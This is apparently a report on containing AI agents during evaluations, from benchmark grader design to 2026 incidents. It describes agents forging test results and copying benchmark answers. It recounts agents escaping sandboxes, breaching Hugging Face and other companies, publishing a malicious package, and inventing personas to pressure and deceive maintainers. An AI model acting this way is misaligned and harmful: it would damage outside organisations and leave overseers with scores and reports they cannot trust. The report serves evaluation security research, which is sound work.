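Inspect runs outside the sandbox, but a scorer that has to execute the agent's code typically does so in the sandbox where the agent worked, alongside any files and processes the agent left behind. METR's Task Standard, a format for writing agent tasks, puts the scoring code in the agent's container and uses separate user accounts to keep the agent and the scoring code apart. SWE-Lancer, another coding benchmark, grades on the agent's machine.

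Harbor, the framework behind Terminal-Bench and a newer coding benchmark, DeepSWE, can run tests in the agent's container or in a separate one. Terminal-Bench 2.0 uses the agent's container. DeepSWE uses a separate one but applies the agent's patch there before testing, so a rogue conftest.py in the patch would be included. In October 2026, Harbor added a tool that runs submitted code under a restricted account, and Terminal-Bench has begun to adopt it.

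Houlamy and colleagues built an alternative, SplitBench, which separates running the tests from judging the results. In one DeepSWE task, the agent must extend a small scripting language so that the expression "abcdef"[::2] returns "ace". SplitBench copies the files that the agent changed into a fresh environment with no network, uses the modified language to evaluate the expression there, and collects the result. A program outside that environment holds the expected answer and compares it with the result. The agent's code could take over the test environment and report that every test had passed, but the outside program would still check only the result of the expression.

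The study made one exception to this rule. In 87 of the 112 DeepSWE tasks it converted, SplitBench accepts the reported results of regression tests, which check that old features still work. An agent could forge those results, but they are not enough on their own to pass a task.

Coding agents converted 180 of the 202 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE to SplitBench, at a median cost of about $10 per task. When the original and SplitBench graders judged the same work, they agreed 98.7% of the time. The converting agents also wrote 429 attacks on the grading. The original graders, which are in current use, accepted 230, more than half. SplitBench accepted none, but that result is uninformative because the study only admitted conversions that rejected all their attacks.

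A later campaign was a fairer test of SplitBench. Houlamy and colleagues asked the closed model Claude Opus 5.5 to pass each task without solving it. In the hardest version, the model could read the grading code but not the expected answers. SplitBench rejected 126 of the 168 completed attempts. Most of the 42 successes exploited tests that had been too loose from the start. In one task, the agent must count the tokens in a dataset, and the test checks only that the right number appears somewhere in a file. One attempt passed by writing every number below ten million. No attempt succeeded through a flaw in SplitBench itself.

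The campaign tested only whether the score was protected. Its instructions barred the attacking model from escaping its container, attacking the host or the network proxy, or posting data to outside services, because the model's own safeguards otherwise stopped the attack. SplitBench also has measures that would protect outsiders. The agent can reach only its model provider and the sites on a task's allowlist, and it never holds the provider's access key. Houlamy and colleagues reviewed the code behind these measures but did not have an agent attack them. They acknowledge that the proxy checks where a connection goes but not what the agent does there.

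They argue that a stronger sandbox alone would not have protected the scores either. The conftest.py trick works just as well inside a virtual machine, because it uses only access that the benchmark grants. Careful grading, however, cannot stop an agent from exploiting a kernel flaw, and SplitBench assumes that agents cannot escape its containers.

In a smaller campaign against the original graders, Claude's safeguards intervened in 264 of 360 attempts. Of the 96 that Claude completed, 71 passed without solving the task. A researcher using an open-weight model without refusals could probably have completed far more attempts, but would also have had less protection if the model had ignored the instruction to leave outside systems alone.

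### Relying on the agent to attempt the task

In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) distinguish between inner and outer protections. Inner protections are constraints on the agent's behaviour that come from its training, such as a tendency to do the task it was given. Outer protections are built into the test environment, such as separate privileges for the agent and the answers. The paper, which grew out of a workshop in April 2026, argues that current benchmarks rely almost entirely on inner protections.

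Most benchmarks in the BenchJack audit put the agent in a container or a virtual machine, so that claim is too strong if it means that benchmarks have no outer protections. But it describes the settings inside many of those containers well. If an agent has root access, an open network and a route to the answers, little except its own inclination keeps it on the task.

The argument is most convincing for security tests, because the skills they measure can also be used to break the test. Abdelnabi and colleagues conclude that the environment must be more secure than the target. If testers ask an agent to find a flaw in a well-checked cryptographic library on an ordinary Linux machine, breaking out of the container may be easier than finding the flaw. The paper illustrates this with a fictional benchmark in which the agent finds the host's container controls, starts a privileged container and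 reads the answers from the host. In AgentBench, a real benchmark, the Docker socket offered much the same route.

Protections within the model are especially unreliable when testing open-weight models, because anyone can alter these protections by fine-tuning. If someone has trained a model to refuse nothing, the original developer's safety tests may no longer apply, and the tester can't assume the model will work on the task as intended, though it may.

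Abdelnabi and colleagues also suggest planting canaries, random values placed where an honest agent has no reason to look. If a canary turns up in the agent's output, the tester should not trust the score. A small team could afford this, but it only reveals a breach afterwards, when the tester can still discard the score but may be too late to prevent harm to an outsider. They also propose spending a fixed budget of, say, $10,000 on running an agent that tries to break the environment, and treating the environment as effectively secure if the money runs out first. Few hobbyists would spend that much before a test.

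### DreamBench-SWE and its discarded first run

*DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026), by an independent researcher, reports on isolation more candidly than most papers. It tests whether coding agents remember what they learned in earlier sessions. In the first two sessions of a task, the agent might see a reviewer's rule that new code must contain an exact marker. In the third, the agent has to use the marker, which no longer appears in the instructions. The test measures memory only if the agent cannot look up the marker elsewhere. The agent ran on GPT-5.5, a closed model.

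Singh had to discard the first set of results because an audit found that the coding agents could read files outside their task folder, and that a second model, which organised the stored memories, could run from the project's top folder. The models could therefore have read the hidden tests and reference solutions. That possibility alone made the scores unusable as evidence, so the audit did not need to prove that a model had read them.

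For the rerun, Singh put each agent in a fresh container with only the current task folder and a read-only copy of the settings and login for the agent program. The hidden tests, solutions and logs were not in the container. If the container failed to start, the run recorded an error instead of continuing without isolation. Singh also planted a canary file on the host, and in three live tests neither the agents nor the memory model could reach it.

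The network stayed open because the agent program inside the container had to call GPT-5.5 over the internet. Singh writes, "We do not claim network isolation." The agent's instructions prohibited network calls, which is an inner protection in Abdelnabi and colleagues' sense. The container also held a copy of the login credentials, so an agent that ignored the instructions could have sent them to an outsider, though nothing in the paper suggests that one did.

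Singh reports that an automatic scanner flagged some results as possibly contaminated, but that the suspicious text came from material the agents were allowed to see. Singh therefore reports no evidence that an agent read the hidden files. Singh also warns that these files are still on the host, so a later change that gives the container access to more folders could expose them again.

DreamBench-SWE thus protects the score fairly well but does little to protect outsiders. That may be reasonable for a test of memory in coding tasks, since none of the tasks involves attacking anything, but the same set-up would be poor for a hacking test. Readers can judge this because Singh describes both the open network and the closed file system.

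### Mock services and real tools

Two benchmarks from 2026 take different approaches to tests in which an agent might do real damage. Both cover open-weight and closed models.

*OpenSkillRisk* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents handle risky skills, which are packages of instructions and code that users download to extend an agent. Its 263 skills come from public marketplaces. Some contain malicious code, and others are dangerous only if the agent uses them beyond what the user asked for. It pairs each skill with an innocent task that would normally trigger the danger.

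Liu and colleagues say their sandbox is meant to prevent harmful side effects on evaluators and external systems. It replaces database operations, deployment commands and calls to outside services with local imitations, which return fixed replies and record what the agent tried to do. It also uses fictional credentials and account names.

This mattered because even the safest combinations of model and agent program took the unsafe action in about 17% of cases. The open-weight GLM 5.1 did so in 19% of cases with one agent program and 21% with another, and the closed Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 53%. With real services and credentials, some of those actions would have caused collateral harm. But imitations catch only the calls their developers foresaw. If code in a skill contacts an unexpected address directly, only a closed network will stop it.

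*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats imitation services as too unrealistic for some attacks. For example, if an attacker plants a false instruction in an agent's memory that takes effect several steps later, a tool with fixed replies would not reproduce the consequences. AgentCanary therefore gives agents real tools that act on material made for the test, including inboxes, web pages and virtual financial accounts, so an agent that pays a fraudster moves no real money.

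Li and colleagues describe these environments as sandboxed and present their design mainly as a way to make the test realistic. Liu and colleagues give outsiders more information by stating which people and systems they want to protect and how. "Sandboxed" implies a boundary but doesn't specify which addresses the agent can contact across it. That detail matters more for AgentCanary's approach, because a working email or browser tool can reach a real person if a network setting is wrong.

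### A small team attacks its own kit

*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how a small team isolated its test runs. It describes a kit for testing agents on one graphics processor, for entrants in a Kaggle competition where coding agents were built on Gemma 4, Google's open-weight model. Entrants could submit one agent a day for official scoring, so they needed to run most of their tests themselves. The first local set-up had no sandbox, so commands written by the model ran directly on the machine.

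AI agents built the kit and other AI agents attacked it, while a human owner approved the isolation and the release. Nguyen uses "verified" to mean checked by AI agents, not by people. The kit went through seven versions. For each, the builders scripted escape attempts with machine-checkable results. Every version passed all its own tests, although the second did so only after corrections to some of the scripts. The independent attackers still found eight serious weaknesses in the first three versions, and the builders found a ninth.

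All nine attacks used something the host shared with the container, and none required breaking out of it. In the first version, which passed all 52 of its tests, the host installed the software package the agent had edited. Installing a Python package can execute its setup.py file, so the agent's code ran outside the container. The agent could also leave a link in its folder to a file on the host, which the host would follow, revealing the file. Another attack reserved 10 gibibytes of the host's disk in five milliseconds.

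The second version had similar problems. The host overwrote one of its own files through a planted link, and its clean-up program also followed links. The attackers could still use up disk space, and they created 200,000 files in 2.4 seconds.

The third version had only one serious weakness, but it is especially relevant to open-weight models. The agent's container had no network connection, but the inference server would fetch web addresses that appeared in requests, so an agent could use the server to contact the outside world. People who serve their own model may overlook this route because they think of the server as a source of text. Nguyen's later versions added a filter between the container and the server that passes only text requests of an approved form.

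In the final version, each job gets a fresh container with no network, an ordinary user account, and limits on memory, processes and disk space. This version passed 200 scripted attempts, and the attackers found no weakness of high or medium severity. Nguyen claims only that no tested attack by the stated adversary succeeded while the code and settings matched a recorded version. Kernel exploits were out of scope, although the containers share the host's kernel. The 200 passes apply to the version on the team's own machine. The public copy differs slightly, and nobody had run it in a container when the paper came out.

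The record suggests that isolation need not greatly reduce the number of tasks an agent solves. On the same 24 tasks, the agent solved 3 and 5 in two runs without a sandbox, and 2 to 4 in each of four runs with different versions of the container. These numbers are too small to rule out a modest effect, but they show no sign of a large one. The final kit completed about 250 runs an hour.

Nguyen also lists six related resources from other people in the competition. Only one, LAB, appears to be about containment. It has a Docker sandbox with 11 tests and a checker for faulty submissions. The others are a cloud set-up with 141 folders of runs, a proxy that imitates how the official scorer handles requests, a dataset with a check on how requests convert to tokens, a tool that detects broken submissions, and a collection of 1,470 attempts testing whether agents should keep their earlier reasoning.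 Nguyen describes them from their public text only, so the other five teams may well have used sandboxes that they saw no reason to publish. Most of what these small teams shared was about reproducing the official score, which is understandable because the prize depends on it.

Competition entries and papers come from people who wanted to publish. Researchers can look for others by scanning the internet for self-hosted model servers and agent tools that accept requests from strangers, but a scan would not show which of these are used for evaluation. A server that answers might belong to a tester, a company with a chatbot or somebody who forgot to switch it off, and the reply would not show whether any agent using it had a sandbox. The scan would also miss careful testers, whose inference servers accept requests only from their own harnesses.

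## The Kimi K3 case: an open-weight model reaches GitHub during a test

On August 6, 2026, the American firm Frontier Security published a blog post about a test in which the open-weight model Kimi K3 was supposed to solve a security challenge but instead downloaded the solution from GitHub. The British institute had no part in the test, and the model did not have to break anything to reach GitHub. The magazine WIRED reported the post first, and other outlets soon gave a mostly misleading description, announcing that a Chinese model had broken out of a British government sandbox.

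### What the model did

Ticong reports that Frontier was testing K3's skill at defensive security work. *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* (Paganini, 2026) describes the task as a capture-the-flag challenge, in which an agent works on a target system until it finds the right answer, called the flag. K3 had a command line, and the environment used Inspect, AISI's framework.

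According to Frontier's account of the run, which Paganini also quotes, K3 first probed the network and found that the sandbox could look up the address of github.com. It then cloned the benchmark's official repository, copying the whole project, solutions included, into the sandbox, and read the solution there. In Frontier's words, "the model didn't solve the task natively at all". The download took one ordinary programming command, and Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* reports that K3 used no zero-day, a flaw that a software maker doesn't yet know about.

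Frontier calls this specification gaming, a term close in meaning to reward hacking. K3 satisfied the scoring rule by submitting the right flag. But it could clone the right repository only if it had identified the benchmark. It may have got the name from the task files or from its training data.

### What the accounts leave open

Press reports disagree about how open the network was. The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) describes outbound internet access as left open. According to Frontier's own post, which Paganini quotes and summarises, the sandbox blocked most websites, but an allowlist for package maintenance let through GitHub, the Python package site pypi.org and the servers of the Linux distribution Debian. Frontier ran the test, so its version should count for more.

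According to Frontier, GitHub was never blocked, and K3 used the command line because that was the tool it had. OODA Loop's *Chinese AI model Kimi escaped its cybersecurity testing environment, researchers say*, which summarises a longer news story, says K3 bypassed the sandbox "by relying on command line tools". That wording could suggest, contrary to Frontier's account, that K3 used the command line to evade a block on web browsing.

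It matters more whether Frontier had told K3 not to look up the answers, because ignoring an explicit ban is more worrying than taking a shortcut nobody mentioned. The press accounts neither quote the task prompt nor mention such a ban. Matt Fredrikson, who teaches at Carnegie Mellon University and runs the AI security firm Gray Swan, was not surprised by the result. He said that a model with a goal but no clearly stated limits may find its own route to the answer, according to *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？* (2026) in the Chinese business newspaper National Business Daily (每日经济新闻). His comment is about models in general and doesn't establish what Frontier's prompt contained. The evidence therefore supports only the weaker claim that K3 took a route Frontier had not intended.

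The press accounts also omit the test date, the number of runs and the name of the challenge, and they include no transcript, network log or configuration file. The test must have taken place between K3's release on July 16 and Frontier's post three weeks later, but it could have been before or after Moonshot published the weights on July 27. Readers therefore can't tell whether Frontier ran the weights itself or used a hosted copy. If it used a hosted copy, the host may have its own record of the run.

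### Whose configuration it was

AISI told WIRED that Frontier's claims were "inaccurate and irresponsible" and that users are responsible for configuring Inspect. It also told Bloomberg, in a report carried by Insurance Journal (2026), that it had not been involved, that its sandbox tool had no "inherent vulnerability", and that Frontier had offered no evidence. The OECD entry places the test in the UK, but Frontier is an American firm and used software that anyone can download.

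According to 每日经济新闻, Frontier replied that it had left Inspect's default configuration unchanged and had given AISI the details privately. It also said it had not intentionally enabled internet access.

This reply doesn't fit neatly with Inspect's documented behaviour. K3 could not have reached any website under the Docker configuration that Inspect generates, and it could normally have reached every website under a custom file that left networking on. Frontier describes access to only some sites, so somebody must have written a list of permitted ones.

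Whoever packaged the benchmark may have allowed the connection, since benchmarks often come with their own sandbox files. It could also have been whoever managed the network on which Frontier ran the test. If the list came with the benchmark, Frontier could sincerely say that it had changed nothing, and AISI could correctly say that Inspect had not opened the connection. AISI's reply would be less convincing if AISI also distributed the benchmark, because users might reasonably expect the supplied files to be safe. Frontier could probably settle the matter by publishing the configuration file.

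### The argument about restraint

The mistake, whoever made it, explains only how K3 was able to reach GitHub. Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, told WIRED that the firm had found a leak, but also that K3 had taken advantage of it, which suggested that the model lacked its rivals' internal guardrails.

A model that leaves an obvious answer key alone limits the damage when an evaluator misconfigures a sandbox, as every evaluator eventually will. K3 had signs that it was not supposed to go online for the solution. The sandbox blocked most websites, the task was to work on a target system, and the repository it copied was the test itself. A person taking an exam would recognise this as cheating even without a written rule. A model's own restraint may matter more when its weights are open, because some people who download them will have no other protection.

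Frontier went further, arguing that the incident is "potentially more harmful" because hostile users can get the same model (quoted in *While American AI Models Race to Commit Felonies, China's Kimi Broke Out*, 2026). This part of the argument is weak, because someone who wants to break into a company needs a model that is able and willing to attack, and gains little from one that looks up test answers. Singer told Bloomberg that the missing guardrails make K3 "a very good hacking model". But K3 did no hacking in this run, and it fell well short of the strongest closed models when UK AISI and CAISI measured its hacking ability.

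Singer's word "guardrails" covers both refusing harmful requests and staying within the intended limits of harmless ones. Frontier's test is evidence only about the second. A model could refuse every request to write an attack and still copy the answers to a test.

AISI's position also has support beyond its short statement to WIRED. Some tests need internet access and others must not have it, so no single network setting would suit every user of Inspect. AISI published documentation on how to choose a sandbox along with its plugins. An evaluator who picks a benchmark is also much better placed than the makers of a general framework to notice that its answers are on GitHub and that access to GitHub must therefore be blocked. After an incident in July during its own tests of closed models, AISI concluded that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

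That is sound advice for evaluators, but it doesn't address Singer's point about the model, because a badly configured test can still reveal something about how a model behaves. AISI had also relied on models' restraint until recently. In the July test, it gave agents internet access without telling them not to misuse it, and later explained that the need for such instructions hadn't been clear with alignment-trained models. In its public statements on K3, AISI doesn't specify which of Frontier's factual claims were inaccurate.

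### What a fair comparison would require

Singer says that K3 lacks something other advanced models have. To support that comparison, Frontier would have to give K3 and several closed models the same challenge, prompt, harness, network settings and token budget. The press accounts describe no such trial.

Even with identical settings, some differences between models would remain. A model that can solve the challenge quickly doesn't need a shortcut, so a weaker model may appear less restrained only because it got stuck. A model that doesn't recognise the benchmark can't clone its repository, even if it would otherwise have done so. Testers could reduce the first problem by choosing challenges that each model solves about equally often without network access. They could reduce the second by leaving an answer key where every model is equally likely to find it.

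Safeguards are harder to equalise. The Next Web reports Frontier's point that the American models in other recent incidents were unreleased, or that testers had deliberately lowered their safeguards, whereas anyone can download K3. This is a good reason not to compare K3's run directly with those incidents, but it isn't evidence that K3 is less restrained. A fair test would include closed models as their developers sell them. In a hacking task, however, a developer's misuse filter might stop the run before testers could learn whether the model would have read the answers, so they would need to run the closed models both with and without the filters.

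They would also need many runs. Suppose K3 takes the shortcut in 30% of runs and a closed model does so in 10%. A tester who runs each model once has a 27% chance of seeing only K3 take it and a 7% chance of seeing only the closed model take it. The other 66% of the time, the two behave alike. The tester would need about 60 runs of each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

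AISI's July test of closed models shows how much a single run can miss. Agents took out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs, including nine of the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A tester who looked at one random Mythos run would have had about a four-in-five chance of seeing no out-of-scope actions. The runs were not independent, because some agents found and used what earlier ones had left online, so the true rates are uncertain.

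Frontier's warnings also weaken the comparison. Paganini reports that Frontier's post predicts any sufficiently skilled agent will find whatever route to the answer the network leaves open. The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment, researchers say* reports that Frontier expected other "high-reasoning" models with similar access to find the same shortcut. If Frontier is right, K3's behaviour is a reason to check the sandbox whichever model is being tested, and is little evidence that K3 is unusual.

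### An open path, with nothing to attack at the end of it

K3 reached GitHub through a connection that the allowlist permitted but Frontier had not expected to work. The case is an open path because K3 did not bypass the boundary in force, which was the block on most websites. It would have been an escape if K3 had reached a blocked site by exploiting a flaw in the filter or relaying traffic through a service on GitHub.

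K3's case most resembles the closed-model tests by Anthropic and Meta, which were accidentally connected to the internet. Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the closed-model incidents had different causes but all lacked monitoring. Monitoring might have caught K3's download too, but it would have had to check what the agent was downloading. The allowlist permits traffic to the site for package maintenance, so the connection alone would not necessarily have looked suspicious.

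The run harmed no outside system because K3 only had to read a public GitHub repository, which anyone can copy without logging in. Once K3 had the answer, the task required nothing more. Wang Tiezhen, who used to work on the Asia-Pacific ecosystem at the model-sharing company Hugging Face, told 每日经济新闻 that K3 had shown no attacking behaviour.

That doesn't make K3 safer than the closed models that attacked real systems. Semafor's *Chinese AI model breaks through constraints* (2026) points out that the answers to K3's test were freely available. If the repository had been private, K3 might have returned to the challenge, given up or tried to break in, and Frontier's test provides no evidence about which. Leaving GitHub accessible also carries risks. In AISI's July test, a closed model used it to propose malicious code to a real software project. An agent needs an account to do this, and the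 reports on K3 don't suggest that it tried to create one.

The incident damaged the test result, because a pass would have shown that K3 could reach GitHub and recognise a benchmark, not that it had the skill Frontier wanted to measure. Anyone who has run the same benchmark with the same allowlist has reason to check which commands the agent used.

### Incidents during training

Moonshot published its technical report on K3 on July 27, ten days before Frontier's post. According to 每日经济新闻, the report warns that more capable agents explore their environments more aggressively and may attempt reward hacking. In early experiments with ordinary containers, unexpected actions by agents caused several kernel crashes and deadlocks, in which processes block one another indefinitely. These containers share the machine's kernel, so a crash caused by one agent can stop everything else on the machine.

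Moonshot moved the agents into small virtual machines, using software called Firecracker, so that each agent has its own kernel and a kernel crash affects only that agent's machine. It chose this over restricting the agents' abilities because some tasks require them to mount disks, run containers or start virtual machines. The change would not have helped in Frontier's test, where the weakness was in the network settings and the host was never in danger. Moonshot declined to comment on that test when the newspaper asked.

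Alibaba has described a more serious case from the training of ROME, an agent it built as part of what it calls an open ecosystem. The company's cloud firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, and the researchers traced it to the agent's tool calls. The agent had opened a reverse tunnel, an outgoing connection through which an outside machine can get in. It had also mined cryptocurrency on processors meant for training, though the training tasks called for neither action.

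Both cases occurred on the developer's own servers, before anyone could download the finished model, so they don't show how outsiders run tests. The closest parallel to K3's behaviour in an evaluation is IQuest-Coder-V1, the open-weight model that copied official fixes on SWE-bench. The BenchJack paper gives the share of IQuest-Coder-V1's answers that were copied, but the press accounts give no comparable rate for K3.

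Other incidents may well have gone unreported. Alibaba's firewall raised an alert, and its staff could match the alert to the agent's actions. A hobbyist whose agent opened the same kind of tunnel from a rented machine might notice only a larger bill.

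## Tests of closed models that reached real systems

The best-documented harm from agentic testing comes from closed models. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, AISI and Meta each disclosed that agents in their cybersecurity tests had acted against outside people or organisations. These evaluators had security staff, expert contractors and privileged access to the models, yet at least two learned of the damage only after another company disclosed a breach. People who test open-weight models usually have far fewer resources. Every incident below involved closed models, so any lesson for open-weight testing is an inference.

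### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent gets a piece of software with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a flag. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block hacking in its public products. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a container without direct internet access and could install software only through Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI hosted.

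OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several earlier warnings that Artifactory was a weak point. In late May, agents in training runs used a flaw in it to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed some of the forbidden access. On June 27, a monitoring tool detected network scanning, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On July 5, after the agents' traffic had crashed Artifactory, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, blocked the flaws it had found and resumed its cyber tests on July 7. By the next day, agents had reached the internet again through another flaw.

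On July 9, two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machine that hosted their sandbox, so Miner's view that the sandbox itself held now looks too generous. OpenAI's network controls then stopped one of the agents from reaching the internet directly, and it went through Artifactory instead.

From July 11 to 13, agents ran their own commands on 41 of the production machines that process datasets for Hugging Face. They obtained production credentials, downloaded four private code repositories and copied parts of private datasets, some of which they put in public repositories. They also used a stranger's account at another company for storage and took over an application belonging to a customer of the cloud provider Modal. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's first public statement, which mentioned only "several credentials"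 and "a limited set of internal datasets". The company had found no sign that the intruder had altered its public models.

Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13, about two days after they first ran code on its machines, and announced the breach on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI received the decisive alert on July 19, when agents attacked its own systems, and its staff connected that attack to the Hugging Face breach on July 20. This was 12 days after the agents in these runs first reached the internet, and almost eight weeks after an internal team noticed similar access in May.

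OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, examine what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through Artifactory. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and the unreleased model powered roughly 95% of the agents involved.

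Many of these agents had unsolvable tasks, because the specified flaw gave no way to reach the flag. Within hours, they worked out how to calculate the flags without attacking anything. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, and expected a scorer to check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check, so the calculated flags would have passed. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer they expected would work.

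OpenAI's own report puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online. Both accounts describe reward hacking, but they suggest different remedies. Storing the answers more securely would reduce the incentive OpenAI describes, but would not have helped much if the agents already had their flags and were trying to learn about the scorer.

The three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period they could examine and could redact non-public information. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read much of the material. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. Their counts of messages and agents are probably more reliable than their account of motives, which depends more on GPT-5.6 Sol's reading.

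### Anthropic's tests at Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 runs. In six of them, across three incidents, a model had broken into real systems. All six runs took place in test environments built by Irregular, a security-testing company based in Tel Aviv.

The models were supposed to attack fictional companies on a closed network, and Anthropic told them in the prompt that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular. Neither company knew about the connection.

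The most serious incident involved Claude Opus 4.7. Irregular had given the fictional target a name that also belonged to a real company with a website. In four runs, the model had trouble reaching the simulated target and attacked the real company instead. It obtained credentials and access to a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In a later assessment, Anthropic said the model also deleted records.

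In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the Python package site PyPI. The site removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed and run it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security vendors that install new packages to inspect them. In the one known intrusion, a vendor's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the vendor's live database.

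In the third incident, an unreleased research model could not reach its fictional target. It scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding in its reasoning that the system was real.

Anthropic found all three incidents on July 24, a day after it began looking. The earliest had gone unnoticed since April. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not detected anything either.

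In a September assessment, Anthropic (2026) reported that the first search, carried out by an AI agent, had missed a set of runs with internet access, which staff found while preparing transcripts for METR. In one of these runs, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after failing to abort its task. Nobody noticed for about seven months. The discovery brought the total to seven runs in four incidents.

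Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that almost no other developer could run a search that large.

### Meta and the other developers that used Irregular

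Meta's case is much less well documented. The test environment was again supposed to have no internet access, but a misconfiguration by Irregular again left the connection open. On August 5, Meta acknowledged that its model had "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service", according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had changed the internal systems of the company it breached.

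Meta did not name that company, and Huo (2026) described its statement as "very brief and vague". It is unclear who noticed the intrusion or how long that took. Irregular told Reuters that the cause was the same environment fault that Anthropic had disclosed the week before. Anthropic had notified Irregular on July 27, nine days before Meta's disclosure, which may have led to the discovery of the case.

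In its statement, Meta attributed the misconfiguration to Irregular. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) also questioned Meta's own arrangements, including its real-time detection and how it authorises reduced safeguards. This seems fair, because even with a contractor running the test, Meta could have asked for proof that the network was closed, or for an alert if the model connected to an outside address.

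Irregular's environments appear in at least two other disclosures. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* links the company to a separate case that OpenAI reported on August 4. In September, Google confirmed that Gemini models had broken into three companies in May during a test by Irregular (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, among others). The models reportedly retrieved no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). A press report quoted by the blogger Simon Willison (2026) adds that Gemini ended each intrusion after determining that the systems belonged to a real company.

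Four developers disclosed incidents in environments from the same supplier. Irregular says the Meta and Anthropic incidents had the same cause, so the four are not independent failures. They show how one supplier's mistake can affect several customers that all believe their sandbox is sealed.

### The UK AI Security Institute's runs

AISI's virtual machines protected the institute's own systems, as intended. No technical barrier protected outsiders, because AISI had given agents open internet access so that they could download tools. AISI acknowledges that it had judged this risk acceptable with earlier models and did not reassess it quickly enough as models improved.

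The test used two simulated networks and seven models. Of the 122 runs, 10 contained out-of-scope actions, 19 in total. Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Most of the 19 were part of a sustained effort by a single Mythos agent, which had apparently mistaken a real open-source project for part of the exercise. It proposed malicious code to the project, invented people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it and, after somebody objected, edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless.

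These invented people emailed the maintainers, and the maintainer who reviewed the code rejected it. According to Willison's summary of AISI's technical paper in a separate post, another person suspected that the code was malicious and opened it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it concluded that several attempts had only narrowly failed, and that people's vigilance had stopped them rather than a technical barrier.

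AISI noticed sooner than Anthropic or OpenAI did. The activity began on July 25, and on the morning of July 28 the institute's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But AISI had no monitoring specific to the evaluation. If the agent had not used Tor, its traffic might have looked much like the ordinary downloads AISI allowed.

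### Why the rates can't be compared

Anthropic's first search found 6 affected runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. AISI found 10 in 122, or about 1 in 12. AISI's rate is more than 1,900 times Anthropic's, but the ratio does not measure the relative danger of their testing.

The biggest difference is that every AISI run had internet access, whereas Anthropic's total covers runs in which Claude could have obtained it. If only 1,000 of those runs had actually been connected, the rate among them would have been 0.6%, about 140 times the published figure.

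The models and tasks also differed. In AISI's test, 21% of the Mythos 5 runs contained an out-of-scope action, compared with about 1% of the runs with other models, so AISI's overall rate depends heavily on the share of runs that used Mythos 5. In some runs, a badly written prompt also made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the intended scope. Anthropic searched a much larger collection of cyber tests, and there is no reason to think that most of them had this defect.

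The two organisations also counted different things. AISI counted out-of-scope actions whether or not they succeeded, while Anthropic counted runs in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real system. AISI's total would probably be much smaller under Anthropic's definition, and Anthropic's might be larger under AISI's, since a model may have probed real systems in other runs without getting in.

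A rate for the OpenAI incident would mean even less, because its agents influenced one another. Of 533 agents active on the message board when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in. They were acting on one agent's discovery, so it would be misleading to count them as hundreds of separate decisions to attack.

A small team that relies on its own clean record instead can exclude, after 100 clean runs, only rates of out-of-scope actions above about 3%, at 95% confidence. This assumes that the runs are independent and that the agent has the same probability p of taking an out-of-scope action in each. The chance of n clean runs in a row is then (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

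A hundred clean runs would be enough to rule out a rate like AISI's 8%. But if the true rate were 1 in 23,500, the team would have a 99.6% chance of seeing 100 clean runs, and would need about 70,000 clean runs to exclude a rate that high. These calculations also assume that somebody would notice a bad run, yet all seven of Anthropic's affected runs passed as clean for months.

### Operational failure or misalignment

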